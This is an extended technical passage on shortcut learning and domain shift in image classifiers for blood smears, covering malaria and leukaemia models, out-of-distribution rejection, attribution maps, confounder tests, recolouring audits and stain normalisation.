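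A different laboratory should not make the same task easier, so a higher score outside suggests that the outside task was simpler or that the team had adapted the model to the new images. On the Munich images, the model's average F1 score was 0.98 for six distinctive types (segmented neutrophils, eosinophils, basophils, lymphocytes, monocytes and immature red cells), but 0.88 for five successive stages of immature white cells, from blasts to band neutrophils. An outside collection with few of these immature stages could therefore give a nearly perfect score without testing the distinctions that matter most in leukaemia. To interpret the 1.00, a reader needs to know which classes the outside test included, how many images it had of each, and whether any of its images had been used for training.

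The Munich score is questionable. Mehmood and colleagues describe setting aside 20% of the original 171,374 images for testing, or about 34,300, and only then adding altered copies to the training set. But their results cover 84,000 test images, about 4,000 per class, which is exactly 20% of the 420,000 images they had after enlarging every class to 20,000. If they split the images after making the copies, altered versions of the same cell could be in both the training and test sets. The public collection also has no patient identifiers, so they could not keep each patient's cells in the same set.

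Other claims about transfer are too vague to assess. In *Improved leukocyte classification in bone marrow cytology using convolutional neural network*, Mehmood, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) sorted six types of white cell and reported 96.5% accuracy after increasing the images' contrast. They describe their result on an outside collection only as "reasonable" in their list of contributions, and they give no figure for it in the abstract. Their method increases the contrast only if the test accuracy is unsatisfactory, so a new laboratory would need its own labelled images to apply this rule.

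According to Mehmood and colleagues, a more demanding comparison tested a bone-marrow model called DeepHeme against 40 specialists across five academic centres. For most of its 23 cell types, the model was statistically no worse than the median specialist. Using readers from several hospitals is valuable because experts disagree about immature cells, but it tests the effect of staining only to the extent that the slides also come from different hospitals.

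For leukaemia in blood smears, the clearest result remains cAItomorph's lower sensitivity on the APL-AML collection.

### Why a falling or stable score can mislead

MalariaNet's false alarms on BBBC041 are what a shortcut would produce. In the NIH set, slides from healthy people contain only uninfected cells, so the network could have learned to associate the tint of those slides with the label "uninfected". It would then label cells with an unfamiliar tint as infected.

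But the network could also have failed while using the right cue. Suppose it learned to look for the purple of the parasite's nucleus, but measured the absolute colour rather than the contrast with the rest of the cell. If another laboratory's stain made every red cell more purple, the network could classify healthy cells as infected. This is domain shift, and it would produce the same false alarms.

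Researchers can use the NIH set to look for the shortcut in the laboratory. A network that relied on the tint of healthy people's slides should give more false alarms on uninfected cells from infected people than on cells from healthy people. If the two rates were equal on new slides, this shortcut would be less likely. Differences between the two groups' red cells could still affect the comparison.

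A stable score can be just as misleading, because the outside laboratory's slides may contain the same correlation that created the shortcut. If two hospitals take their rare leukaemias from an archive and their healthy slides from last week, a model that recognises old stain could do equally well in both. Adding a third hospital that collects its slides the same way would make the result look more convincing without exposing the shortcut.

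A change in the mix of cells can also hide a decline in a model's performance. Suppose a model classifies 98% of easy cells and 70% of difficult ones correctly. If its original test set has equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 84%. In a new laboratory, it classifies only 88% of easy cells and 48% of difficult ones correctly, but 90% of the cells there are easy, so its overall accuracy is still 84%. Reporting accuracy for each cell type would reveal the decline, as long as each type has a similar mix of easy and difficult cells in both test sets.

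AUC can also stay stable when all the scores shift, which could have happened in the APL study. An outside test should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at a threshold fixed beforehand.

### Debris, platelets and damaged cells

Unfamiliar images also turn up in the laboratory where a model was developed. Stain deposits can look like malaria parasites, and so can a platelet lying on a red cell, because it appears as a small purple body inside the cell's outline. A person can refocus the microscope to see whether the object lies above the cell, but a model that receives a single flat image cannot.

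Even rare mistakes of this kind matter in malaria. If a model mistook debris for a parasite in one red cell per thousand, a healthy person would appear to have 0.1% of their red cells infected. Examining more cells would not correct this figure, because a badly filtered stain leaves deposits all over a slide. The number of false parasites would also vary from one batch of stain to the next, so an average over many slides could hide a few on which the model fails badly.

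The NIH set's uninfected images include stain deposits, so a model trained on them can learn to distinguish deposits from parasites. But these deposits come from one laboratory, and Hou and colleagues do not report separately how often MalariaNet mistakes deposits or platelets for parasites. The specificity of 97.4% does not measure this, because most uninfected cells have no debris on them. If deposits were rare, the model could mistake every one for a parasite and still have a high specificity. A more informative evaluation would use complete smears from people whom a sensitive genetic test had shown to be free of malaria. An expert would then sort the false alarms into deposits, platelets and other objects.

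One remedy is to give the model a class for debris. The Munich bone-marrow collection has an "artefact" class, and the model of Mehmood and colleagues recognised 90% of the 4,088 test images in that class and labelled the remaining 400 or so as cells. About 6% of the images it labelled as artefacts were cells, and the team mentions confusion with immature white cells in particular. The real error rates are probably higher, given the doubts about how the team separated its test images. A debris class also covers only debris that resembles the training examples.

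Smudge cells are white cells that burst when the technician spreads the blood. The same model had an F1 score of 1.00 for them, though the same reservation about the test images applies. They are hard to classify simply as artefacts, because fragile white cells, which burst more easily, are common in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. A model that ignored every smudge would miss a sign of that disease, but a technician who pressed too hard could mislead a model that counted smudges as evidence.

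Storage affects whole samples. The readers in Irding and colleagues' study could record the damage by giving a smear a low score. A classifier trained only on fresh blood has no equivalent output, so it must assign each damaged cell to one of its usual types.

### Models that decline to answer

Software can also learn to recognise unfamiliar images. PathoSafe, which He and colleagues added to MalariaNet, does this without changing the network. For each cell, it takes the 64 features that MalariaNet computes just before its final decision and measures how far they are from those of the training cells. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the device gives no diagnosis and refers the cell to a specialist.

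PathoSafe is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training cells vary in each direction. An offset of 2 is ordinary in a direction where the training cells have a standard deviation of 2, but extreme in one where it is 0.5. Dividing the offset by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second.

A full calculation would take too much memory for a cheap microcontroller, so PathoSafe uses an approximation. It first rescales the 64 features to a standard length and subtracts the training cells' average, which gives a list of differences *d*. It then finds the part of *d* that lies along each of the eight directions in which the training cells vary most. If *p*ᵢ is the size of that part and λᵢ is the training cells' variance in that direction, the score is

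*S* = *p*₁²/λ₁ + … + *p*₈²/λ₈ + (|*d*|² − *p*₁² − … − *p*₈²)/λ̄

The last term covers the other 56 directions together, using their average variance λ̄. PathoSafe stores all the numbers it needs in 816 bytes and takes about 31 microseconds per cell.

The team set the threshold so that 95% of a separate group of NIH cells would pass. In the final test, PathoSafe rejected these shares of the images:

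| Images | Number | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NIH red cells | 4,134 | 5.7 |
| BBBC041 red cells | 5,452 | 92.6 |
| White blood cells | 975 | 99.7 |
| Cervical cells | 813 | 93.5 |
| Parasite eggs | 10,532 | 84.3 |

PathoSafe's score ranked a BBBC041 cell as less familiar than an NIH cell in 98% of pairs, compared with 78% for the network's own confidence, measured by its highest softmax probability. He and colleagues attribute the weakness of the confidence score partly to MalariaNet having only two classes, so the gap might be smaller in a model with more classes.

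PathoSafe would have prevented most of MalariaNet's false alarms on BBBC041, but only by referring nearly every cell to a microscopist. Adding PathoSafe would make a clinic with that stain and scanner safer than using MalariaNet alone. MalariaNet would still label the 7.4% of BBBC041 cells that PathoSafe accepted, about 400, and those labels could be wrong.

Even in a familiar laboratory, a device that examined 1,000 cells per person would reject about 57 of them. A specialist could not review that many cells for every patient, so the device would need a rule for the whole slide. He and colleagues suggest referring a slide when the device rejects too large a share of its cells, but they have not tested this. The rule should work well for a new stain or scanner, since the difference between rejecting 6% and 93% of cells would be obvious after a few dozen cells. It would not help with a single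 stain deposit among a thousand normal cells, because one more rejection would hardly change the total. It could also do harm if the device rejected infected cells more often than healthy ones, since a person with a light infection may have only a few infected cells in the sample.

The team states that its experiments do not establish how PathoSafe handles stain deposits, overlapping cells and poor focus. These are the most relevant cases, and they are harder to tell from normal images than the ones tested. Parasite eggs and cervical cells do not normally appear in blood smears, and white cells look very different from red ones. The BBBC041 result may also depend partly on how the cells were cut out. Loddo and colleagues point out that NIH cells have a black background, so a collection that kept its natural background could look unfamiliar for that reason alone.

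He and colleagues also tried repairing images instead of rejecting them. They trained a small network to restore degraded images before MalariaNet classified them. This raised accuracy on degraded cells from 76 to 93%, while accuracy on clean cells fell from 95.7 to 94.3%. But the training and test images had the same kinds of simulated damage, so the result shows only that software can undo the kinds of damage it was trained on.

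Rejecting unfamiliar images offers little protection against shortcuts. In the example of old and fresh leukaemia slides, a tenth of the leukaemia slides in the training set were fresh, so a fresh slide from a new leukaemia patient would have a familiar stain and familiar cells. A method like PathoSafe would probably accept the slide, and the model would then classify the patient as healthy because the stain is fresh.

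## How to find out which cues a model uses

SCEMILA, a multiple-instance model from Munich, separated 129 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) from 60 healthy stem-cell donors without error. Hehr, Sadafi and colleagues (2023) split their data by patient in *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes*, so the model could not have succeeded by recognising slides from its training. But we cannot tell from a perfect score which difference between the two groups the model used.

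The smears came from the archive of the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, which processed them between 2009 and 2020. According to The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the images, the same laboratory collected, diagnosed and scanned every sample, so a difference between laboratories cannot explain the result, but slide age might. Hehr and colleagues state that the samples are not matched in time, because some subtypes are much rarer than others. In the main text, they do not name the stain or give separate dates for the patients' and donors' slides.

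Biology could also explain the perfect score. The team kept only those AML smears in which immature cells (myeloblasts, promyelocytes and myelocytes) made up at least 20% of the white cells. Healthy blood has almost none, so counting these cells would probably have separated the groups just as well. If the slides also differed in tint, either cue would have been enough, and further tests are needed to tell which one the model used.

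### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the pixels that contributed most to a model's output, by some stated rule. Integrated gradients, the method that Sidhom's team used in the APL study, compares an image with a baseline, a reference image that the user chooses. Let *x*ᵢ be the value of pixel *i* in the image, *x*′ᵢ its value in the baseline, and *F* the model's score. The method moves from the baseline to the image in small steps and measures at each step how strongly the score responds to pixel *i*:

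IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The values for all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), so the map explains only why the image scores differently from the baseline. A pixel that is the same in both gets a value of zero, however much the model depends on it.

This is a problem if the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, because blurring barely changes the overall colour. Suppose a flawed model uses only the average blueness of the image, *m*, so that *F* = *g*(*m*). The average stays the same at every step from the blurred copy to the sharp one. With *N* pixels, the formula becomes

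IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × *g*′(*m*)/*N*

These values add up to zero because both copies have the same tint and therefore the same score. The tint receives no attribution in total, even though it alone determines the model's answer.

The map would still have small positive or negative values at individual pixels wherever the sharp and blurred copies differ, mainly at the edge of the nucleus and in the chromatin and granules. Software often rescales a map so that its strongest pixels stand out. The rescaled map would highlight the structures that a haematologist examines, even though the model used only tint.

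The blurred copies that Sidhom and colleagues added as a third class in training would be a convenient baseline, but they could also make the map show what makes an image sharp, whatever the diagnosis. The model's probability of APL is the probability that the image is sharp multiplied by the probability that a sharp image shows APL. If the second probability depends only on tint, which blurring doesn't change, it is the same for both copies. The APL score might still rise from almost 0 for the blurred copy to 0.9 for the sharp one, entirely because the first probability rises.

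A black baseline is better at exposing a colour cue. For the flawed model above, the resulting map would give every pixel, including those in the empty background, a value in proportion to its brightness. Whatever the baseline, a developer should compare *F*(*x*) with *F*(*x*′) before interpreting the map, because the map explains only the difference between the two scores, and that difference may be close to zero.

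Other kinds of map have similar limitations. *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms* used occlusion on bone-marrow smears, covering one part of an image at a time and measuring how much the output changed. Nuclei were highly important by this measure. This is good evidence that the output depends on them, but it does not separate the effect of their shape from that of their colour. Occlusion also hardly registers a cue that affects the whole slide, such as tint, because the cue remains visible in the rest of the image when one part is covered.

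Altalhi and Alzahrani (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Decisions in Leukemia Diagnostics Using Explainable AI*, combined 66,550 images from seven public sources and used two kinds of map to explain their models' decisions. Pooling sources is risky if one source supplies most of the images of one disease, because a network can then identify the disease by recognising the source. It could recognise the source from the colour of the cells, so a map centred on the cell would not show whether the network had relied on signs of the disease or of the source.

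Multiple-instance models also assign attention to whole cells. An expert labelled 1,983 cells from four patients whom SCEMILA had classified correctly. In the patient with APL, 89% of the cells in the top quarter by attention were relevant to AML, while 77% of those in the bottom quarter were healthy or unrelated to it. A tint shared by the whole slide would not produce this ranking, so SCEMILA distinguishes abnormal cells from ordinary ones. But attention only determines how much each cell counts, so the model could give the blasts the most weight and still base the diagnosis partly on their tint.

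Attention also does not show whether a cell counts for or against a diagnosis. Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, solve this for models that take a weighted average of the images' features and apply a linear classifier to it. The score for class *c* then splits exactly into one term per image:

*s*_c = Σₖ *a*ₖ(*w*_c · *h*ₖ) + *b*_c

where *a*ₖ is the attention to image *k*, *h*ₖ its features, *w*_c the classifier's weights for the class and *b*_c a constant. A positive term is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. Their images show brain tissue, but the formula applies equally to blood cells. If ordinary lymphocytes from leukaemia patients had positive terms for leukaemia, the model would be using something other than blasts.

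### Background-only tests

Another approach is to remove the cells and see whether a network can still predict the diagnosis. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 sets of cancer images in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from each corner and the centre of every image, then trained four common networks on the squares alone. The networks were up to 93% accurate, which the team takes as a sign that standard tests on these sets can be unreliable.

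The 93% figure, which comes from a set of skin photographs, is much weaker evidence than it seems. All four networks scored exactly 93.42% for all four corners. Such identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they would occur if every network always gave the more common answer and that answer was correct for 93.42% of the test images.

Several other results have the same explanation. For a set of bowel-tissue images, the team trained the networks on equal numbers of images from each class. One network scored about 81% on every set of squares. Its other figures match those of a network that gave every square the same label (the table's column headings seem to have been swapped). About 81% of the test images must therefore have had that label, so always giving it would score about 81%, not the 50% that the team treats as chance. Another network scored 82.5% on squares from one corner,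 but the average of its sensitivity and specificity was about 58%, where 50% is chance. In a large collection of skin images with balanced classes, most networks did no better than chance on the squares.

Some squares do contain real information. Before balancing, one network classified 90% of the central squares from the bowel-tissue set correctly, well above 81%. But tissue fills these images, so even a small square may show part of the disease. Squares from the centre of a skin photograph can also contain part of the lesion.

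None of the 13 sets is described as containing blood smears, and four are the same breast-tissue collection at different magnifications. For a blood smear, a developer could cut out the plasma between the cells. This would also follow up on the maps by Schouten and colleagues, which suggested that networks trained on few leukaemia images relied on the area around the cell. The method would not work on the NIH malaria images, because their background is black.

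If a network can predict the diagnosis from plasma alone, the slides of the two groups differ outside the white cells. That difference may be biological, since myeloma protein can tint the plasma. The test also uses a new network trained only on background, so it does not show whether the original model used the background. To test the original model, the developer could paste cells from leukaemia slides onto the background of healthy ones and see whether its predictions change. Even if a network cannot predict the diagnosis from plasma, the original model may still use a shortcut, because a stain can change the colour of nuclei and leave the plasma clear.

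### Probes for hidden variables

A probe is a model trained to predict something other than the disease, such as the stain, scanner or slide date, from either the images or the disease model's internal features. In *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 9,674 images of kidney tissue from 365 slides, three hospitals and four stains. Their networks identified the stain almost perfectly, but the four stains colour different parts of the tissue, which makes them easier to tell apart than two batches of Wright stain would be.

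A network may encode the stain without using it for the diagnosis. Suppose an encoder describes each cell with two numbers, one for how much it resembles a blast and one for its blueness. A probe could read the stain batch from the second number without error. But if the final classifier gives that number a weight of zero, changing the stain has no effect on the diagnosis.

Daouk and colleagues therefore also tested whether the stain influenced the diagnosis. They gave one network two outputs, one for the type of kidney damage and one for the stain, and trained it to reduce

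*L* = μ₁*L*(damage) + μ₂*L*(stain)

where each *L* on the right measures the errors of one output. A positive μ₂ rewards the network for identifying the stain, and a negative one penalises it. If the network had relied on stain to classify the damage, its accuracy on damage should have risen with μ₂. It did not change significantly, and the team concludes that stain caused no measurable shortcut.

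The conclusion is plausible, but negative values of μ₂ did not necessarily remove the stain information. They pushed the stain output's accuracy below chance, and an output that is wrong more often than a random guess still contains information about the right answer. When μ₂ was zero, accuracy was at chance only because the output had not been trained. A simpler check is to count how often each kind of damage occurs under each stain. If the shares are similar across stains, using the stain would not help the network classify the damage.

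Medical devices can leave traces that are much harder to see than a stain. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared two scanners of the same make and model that image blood vessels using laser pulses and sound. Even after the team corrected the visible differences, networks identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. Given only about 1% of the image at a single wavelength, they still reached 0.74. Two slide scanners of the same model may also leave traces that a technician cannot see.

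### Planted confounders

Researchers can also create a shortcut on purpose by linking a harmless factor to the diagnosis in the training data. Bender and colleagues trained one group of networks to detect artery disease from scans in which the scanner was linked to the disease, and another from scans with no such link. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the scanner predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The linked data had a phi of −0.5. With groups of equal size, that would mean 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people were scanned on the same device. The link in the old-slide example, with 90% and 10%, is stronger, equivalent to a phi of 0.8.

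The networks trained on data that linked disease to the scanner did well when the test data had the same link, and steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. They tended to classify images from one scanner as diseased and images from the other as healthy, and their specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two (95% interval 19 to 75). The networks trained without the link performed about equally well on all the test sets. Both groups could have identified the scanner from the images, but only the networks trained with the link had learned to use it to predict disease.

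Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel did a similar experiment on pneumonia in chest X-rays in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*. They linked the disease to the patient's age group completely, at 95%, at 85% or not at all. With a complete link, for example, every image of pneumonia might come from a child and every healthy image from an adult. Scores stayed high on test data with the same link and generally fell on balanced data, most of all when the link was complete. Three network designs gave almost the same results, so choosing another design would not have prevented the problem. The team acknowledges that the networks may have used a difference in equipment instead of age, because the children's and adults' images came from different countries.

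Experiments with planted shortcuts show that a network will learn a certain cue when the data make it useful, but not that an existing model has learned it. They can also be used to check the other tests. If a developer plants a stain shortcut and the resulting model's attribution map looks normal, a normal map for another model is no evidence that that model ignores stain.

A team could make two smears from each tube of blood and stain them in different batches. It would then train a model on leukaemia smears mostly from one batch and healthy smears mostly from the other. In the test set, it could reverse this pairing by using each person's second smear. Any change in a person's result would have to come from the slide, because the blood is the same. This requires twice as many slides, but it uses real stain instead of a digital imitation.

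### Simple baselines and tests within subgroups

Records alone can show how much of a model's score might come from a confounder. Schnorrenberg and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's disease from brain tissue next to the diseased area, using 245 slides from 186 patients. Some slides were small because the team had cut away a tumour, and others were larger biopsies that had missed the disease. The best model averaged 80% accuracy across three broad classes (tumour, inflammation and healthy), where chance is 33%. A formula that used only tissue size reached 78%.

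The comparison proves only that slide size could explain much of the model's success, although the team concludes that it does. The model takes a weighted average over the pieces of a slide, so its classifier does not directly receive the number of pieces. The model may instead have used another trace of how the tissue was collected, or real signs of disease. On three finer tasks, predictions from size alone were close to chance and the models did better, so they must have used something else.

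For SCEMILA, the patient's age is one such baseline. *A Study of Age and Sex Bias in Multiple Instance Learning* reports that the oldest group, aged about 73 to 86, included no healthy donors, so all 29 people in it had AML. The rule "over 73 means AML" would find 22% of the AML patients without a false alarm, which is an AUC of 0.61. Age alone cannot explain a perfect score, but slide dates might also contribute. The same study found that healthy donors of both sexes were classified accurately, so sex is an unlikely explanation.

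Testing a model within subgroups holds the confounder constant. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* summarises the study of tumour biomarkers by Dawood and colleagues, which covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four kinds of cancer. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models only on high-grade breast cancers, for example, or only on tumours with a certain DNA-repair defect. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record.

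A model may also score lower within a subgroup because the task is harder there, even if it uses no shortcut. High-grade tumours resemble each other more than tumours in general do, so they may be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues' design avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same subgroup, one trained with the link and one without it.

The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy can hide a shortcut that sensitivity and specificity reveal. In the earlier example, a model reports mutation A whenever it detects mutation B. It reports A in all 90 patients with B and is right for 80 of them, so its accuracy in this group is 89%, higher than its overall 85%. But its sensitivity in the group is 100% and its specificity is 0%, which shows that it cannot distinguish the patients with A from those without it.

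Subgroup tests fail when the confounder and the diagnosis overlap completely. In the APL study, every slide from before 2018 came from a patient with APL, so there were no slides from people without APL to compare them with. A test of SCEMILA could use patients and donors from the same years, if both groups have enough slides. It could also use the collection released by Helmholtz Munich (2026), which has 201,560 cell images from 409 people, including patients with acute leukaemia and healthy donors. All the images come from the same Munich laboratory in 2021 and 2022. The shorter period limits changes in the stain, but not differences in how the patients' and donors' blood reached the laboratory.

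### Recolouring

The most direct test for a colour shortcut is to change only the stain in an image and run the model again. The developer converts each pixel's brightness to absorbance, then raises or lowers the absorbance as more or less dye would. With 20% more dye, a nucleus that had let through 50% of the green light would let through 44%. The changes should stay within the range seen on real slides, since a model may fail on an impossible colour for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

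The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of images for which the model's answer changes. But a model can depend heavily on colour without changing its answer. In the old-slide example, a fresh slide with blast-like cells had a 39% probability of leukaemia. Recolouring it to look old would raise that to 98%, so the answer would flip. When the cells were stronger evidence of leukaemia, the fresh slide started at 68% and would rise to over 99%, so the answer would stay the same. The odds of leukaemia increase 81-fold in both cases, so a developer should report the change in odds as well as the flip rate.

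If altering an image's colours changes the model's output a lot, the output depends on colour, which is one of the three conditions for a shortcut. The colour may still be relevant to the disease, since a malaria model should respond to the purple of a parasite's nucleus.

Digital recolouring only approximates changes in Romanowsky staining, because longer staining changes the shade of a nucleus as well as its darkness. Recolouring also tests only for colour cues, so it misses others such as blur and the bubbles that form in stored blood.

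### An audit of an imagined leukaemia model

Suppose a hospital wants to check a model that separates acute leukaemia from healthy blood. The test set has 200 patients with leukaemia and 200 healthy people, and none of their slides were in the training set. The model has an AUC of 0.93 and correctly classifies 171 people in each group. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The laboratory starts with its records because they are already available. It freezes the model and its threshold, then lists the stain supplier, scanner, slide date and time from blood draw to smear for each person. The hospital changed stain suppliers two years ago. It had used the old stain for 140 of the 200 leukaemia slides but only 40 of the 200 healthy ones. The rule "old stain means leukaemia" would have a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.75.

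Next, the laboratory trains a small network on the plasma between the cells. The network identifies the supplier almost perfectly and leukaemia with an AUC of 0.74. That AUC is about what the supplier alone would give, so the plasma seems to contain little other information about the diagnosis. The original model could have learned to use the stain, but this step does not show that it did.

The laboratory then divides the model's results by stain:

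| | Leukaemias detected | Healthy people cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stain | 132 of 140 (94%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 0.90 |
| New stain | 39 of 60 (65%) | 148 of 160 (93%) | 0.90 |
| All | 171 of 200 (86%) | 171 of 200 (86%) | 0.93 |

The model misses a third of the leukaemias on the new stain, the only one the hospital still uses. Its sensitivity differs between the stains by 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 42, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A laboratory that looked only at the AUC column might still approve the model, because the AUC is almost as high within each stain as overall. The model gives every slide with the old stain a higher score, which shifts slides with and without leukaemia alike and leaves the AUC within each stain unchanged.

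The patients whose slides had the old stain might have had more advanced disease, with more blasts in their blood. To test this, the laboratory recolours the new slides to match the old stain. If the number of detected leukaemias rises from 39 to about 57 of 60, and the number of healthy people cleared falls from 148 to about 92 of 160, colour explains the whole difference. If the results hardly change, the laboratory should compare blast counts and look for another cue, such as the scanner. It should also convert some images to absorbance and back without changing the dye, to check that the conversion itself does not affect the answers.

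The laboratory can also test for cues in ordinary cells by giving the model one random white cell per person, using only slides with the new stain. If 20% of the patients' cells are blasts, a model that recognises only blasts can reach an AUC of at most 0.6, because the other 80% of cells give it no information. A higher AUC would mean that the patients' ordinary cells also look different. Leukaemia could be the cause, but so could a delay before smearing. To check the effect of delay, the laboratory can take blood from a few healthy volunteers, leave it standing for as long as the patients' samples usually wait, and see whether the model starts to flag it.

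If the old stain is still on sale, the laboratory can check the recolouring result with real slides. It makes two smears from the blood of each of the next 30 patients, stains one with the old product and the other with the new, and compares the model's scores for the two. This takes more work than the digital test, but it captures changes in shade that software may not reproduce.

The last step is to test the audit itself. The laboratory adds a slight artificial tint to 75% of the leukaemia images and 25% of the healthy ones, then retrains a copy of the model on them. It then repeats the subgroup and recolouring tests for that tint. If the tests fail to detect it, they could also have missed a real cue of similar strength in the original model.

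## How shortcuts are removed, and when they cannot be

A developer whose model depends on the stain can change the slides, recolour the images or train the network differently. All three need training slides that separate the effect of the disease from that of the stain, and some collections have none.

### When every diseased slide is old

Suppose all 500 leukaemia slides come from an archive and all 500 healthy slides are fresh. The nuclei on the leukaemia slides are on average 6 units darker on some scale. Part of that difference, *d*, may come from the disease and part, *a*, from slide age. The slides show only that

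*d* + *a* = 6

The disease could account for all, some or none of the difference. The images would be the same in each case, so collecting another thousand slides the same way would give a more precise measurement of the total difference but would not show how much of it is due to the disease. The same is true of any other feature a network can compute from these images.

A program will still produce an answer, but it will rest on an assumption that developers cannot check using those slides. For example, a developer might assume that age changes colour but never shape, and train the network on outlines alone. If the archived blood had also waited longer before smearing, its nuclei would have changed shape too, and the assumption would be wrong. Using information from other slides is better. Eckardt and colleagues' networks learned to recognise promyelocytes and Auer rods from labels on individual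 cells, so they did not have to learn these signs by comparing patients with healthy people.

### What some overlap makes possible

A few exceptions to the pattern are enough to separate the two effects. The table uses the earlier example, in which a tenth of the leukaemia slides are fresh and a tenth of the healthy slides are old, with invented values for the average darkness of the nuclei.

| | Old slides | Fresh slides |
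|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 16 (450 slides) | 14 (50 slides) |
| Healthy | 12 (50 slides) | 10 (450 slides) |

A comparison that ignores slide age gives 15.8 for leukaemia and 10.2 for healthy blood, a difference of 5.6. Among slides of the same age the difference is 4, so the other 1.6 comes from age.

**Matching** keeps the same number of slides from each of the four groups. Here that number is 50, so the developer discards 800 of the 1,000 slides, including 400 from people with leukaemia.

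Reweighting keeps every slide but counts each of the 100 exceptions nine times as much as an ordinary slide, which makes the comparison less precise. If a share *p* of *n* slides follows the pattern, and the groups are equally large with equally variable slides, the reweighted comparison is as precise as one that uses 4*p*(1 − *p*)*n* slides with no link between age and diagnosis. For 1,000 slides, that equivalent number is 360 when *p* is 0.9, compared with 200 for matching, and it falls to 40 when *p* is 0.99 and zero when *p* is 1. A large network can also memorise the few heavily weighted slides, and then the correction fails on new patients.

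In the study of acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), matching by period would have caused a tolerable loss of precision. By the earlier estimate, about 7 of the 22 APL patients in the discovery group dated from before 2018, a period from which the group had no patients with other leukaemias. Leaving them out would have reduced the precision of the comparison from that of about 64 patients split into two equal groups to that of about 48. Reweighting could not have made the older slides usable, because there were no slides of the same age from patients with other leukaemias to compare them with.

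When there is no overlap, the easiest remedy may be to search the archive for healthy slides, since normal smears are easier to find than a rare leukaemia. Adding 100 old healthy slides to the 500 old leukaemia slides would allow a comparison as precise as one with about 333 slides split equally between the two groups. This works only if the laboratory prepared and stored both kinds in the same way.

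Re-staining takes more work. The laboratory would wash the dye out of the slides and stain them again, which puts irreplaceable material at risk. It would have to do the same to the fresh slides, in batches that mix both diagnoses. If it re-stained only the archive, the traces of washing would become the new shortcut. Re-staining would also not reverse changes that happened before the first staining, such as damage to cells while they sat in the tube.

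### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours the images instead of the slides. It starts from each pixel's absorbance, also called its optical density:

OD_c = −log₁₀(*I*_c / *I*₀,_c)

Here *c* is the red, green or blue channel of the camera, *I*_c is the light that reaches it, and *I*₀,_c is the light that passes through empty glass. The optical densities of separate dyes add up, so with two dyes

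OD = *q*₁**v**₁ + *q*₂**v**₂

The stain vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ each list how strongly one unit of a dye absorbs red, green and blue light. The dye amounts *q*₁ and *q*₂ vary from pixel to pixel.

Suppose a unit of blue dye has the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and a unit of red dye (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). A pixel that lets through 32% of the red light, 22% of the green and 63% of the blue has optical densities of about 0.50, 0.65 and 0.20. These densities correspond to half a unit of each dye. If this slide took up 25% more blue dye than a reference slide, the software reduces the blue amount to 0.4 units and converts the result back into light. The pixel then lets through 39% of the red light, 25% of the green and 65% of the blue.

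Developers of tissue software use this method for haematoxylin and eosin, the usual pair of tissue stains, which give nuclei a blue-purple colour and most other material a pink one. The Macenko method estimates the two vectors from the colours in the image. The Reinhard method does not separate the dyes. It converts the image to a colour scale with one channel for lightness and two for hue, and then shifts and stretches each channel to match a reference:

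*x*′ = (*x* − μ) × σ_ref/σ + μ_ref

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation.

A two-dye method fits Romanowsky stains poorly because the purple of the nuclei comes from a complex of azure B and eosin Y. The complex absorbs light differently from either dye alone, so it needs its own vector. Suppose that vector is (0.5, 1.0, 0.2) and a pixel contains 0.6 units of the complex and no other dye. The best fit using only the blue and red dyes above would be 0.28 units of blue and 0.52 of red.

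The error matters when the software corrects a slide with weak eosin. If the slide took up 10% less eosin than the reference, the software raises all red amounts by about 11%, including the red it wrongly assigned to the nuclei. In the simplest chemical model, the amount of the complex is proportional to the eosin concentration, so it also falls by 10%, and the nuclei lose 10% of both the red and the blue that the software finds in them. The correction restores their red but not their blue, so the red cells would regain their pink while the nuclei would have the wrong shade.

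Adding a third vector doesn't fully solve the problem. Three colour channels are just enough to solve for three amounts, which leaves no spare data to check the fit. The purple is also close to a mixture of the other two colours, so a little camera noise would produce large errors in the amounts. The Macenko method might do better than this suggests, since it would probably use the pink of the red cells and the purple of the nuclei as its vectors. It would then be least reliable for other colours, such as blue cytoplasm and orange granules.

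Normalisation can also erase signs of disease. A blast's nucleus nearly fills its image, so the image is darker on average than a neutrophil's. When applied to single cells, the Reinhard method gives both images the same average, which makes the blast's nucleus paler. A safer method would estimate one correction for the whole slide from the red cells, but iron deficiency makes red cells pale, and the software would treat that as weak stain. In a collection with no overlap, giving every slide the same average darkness would remove all 6 units of the difference, including any part the disease caused.

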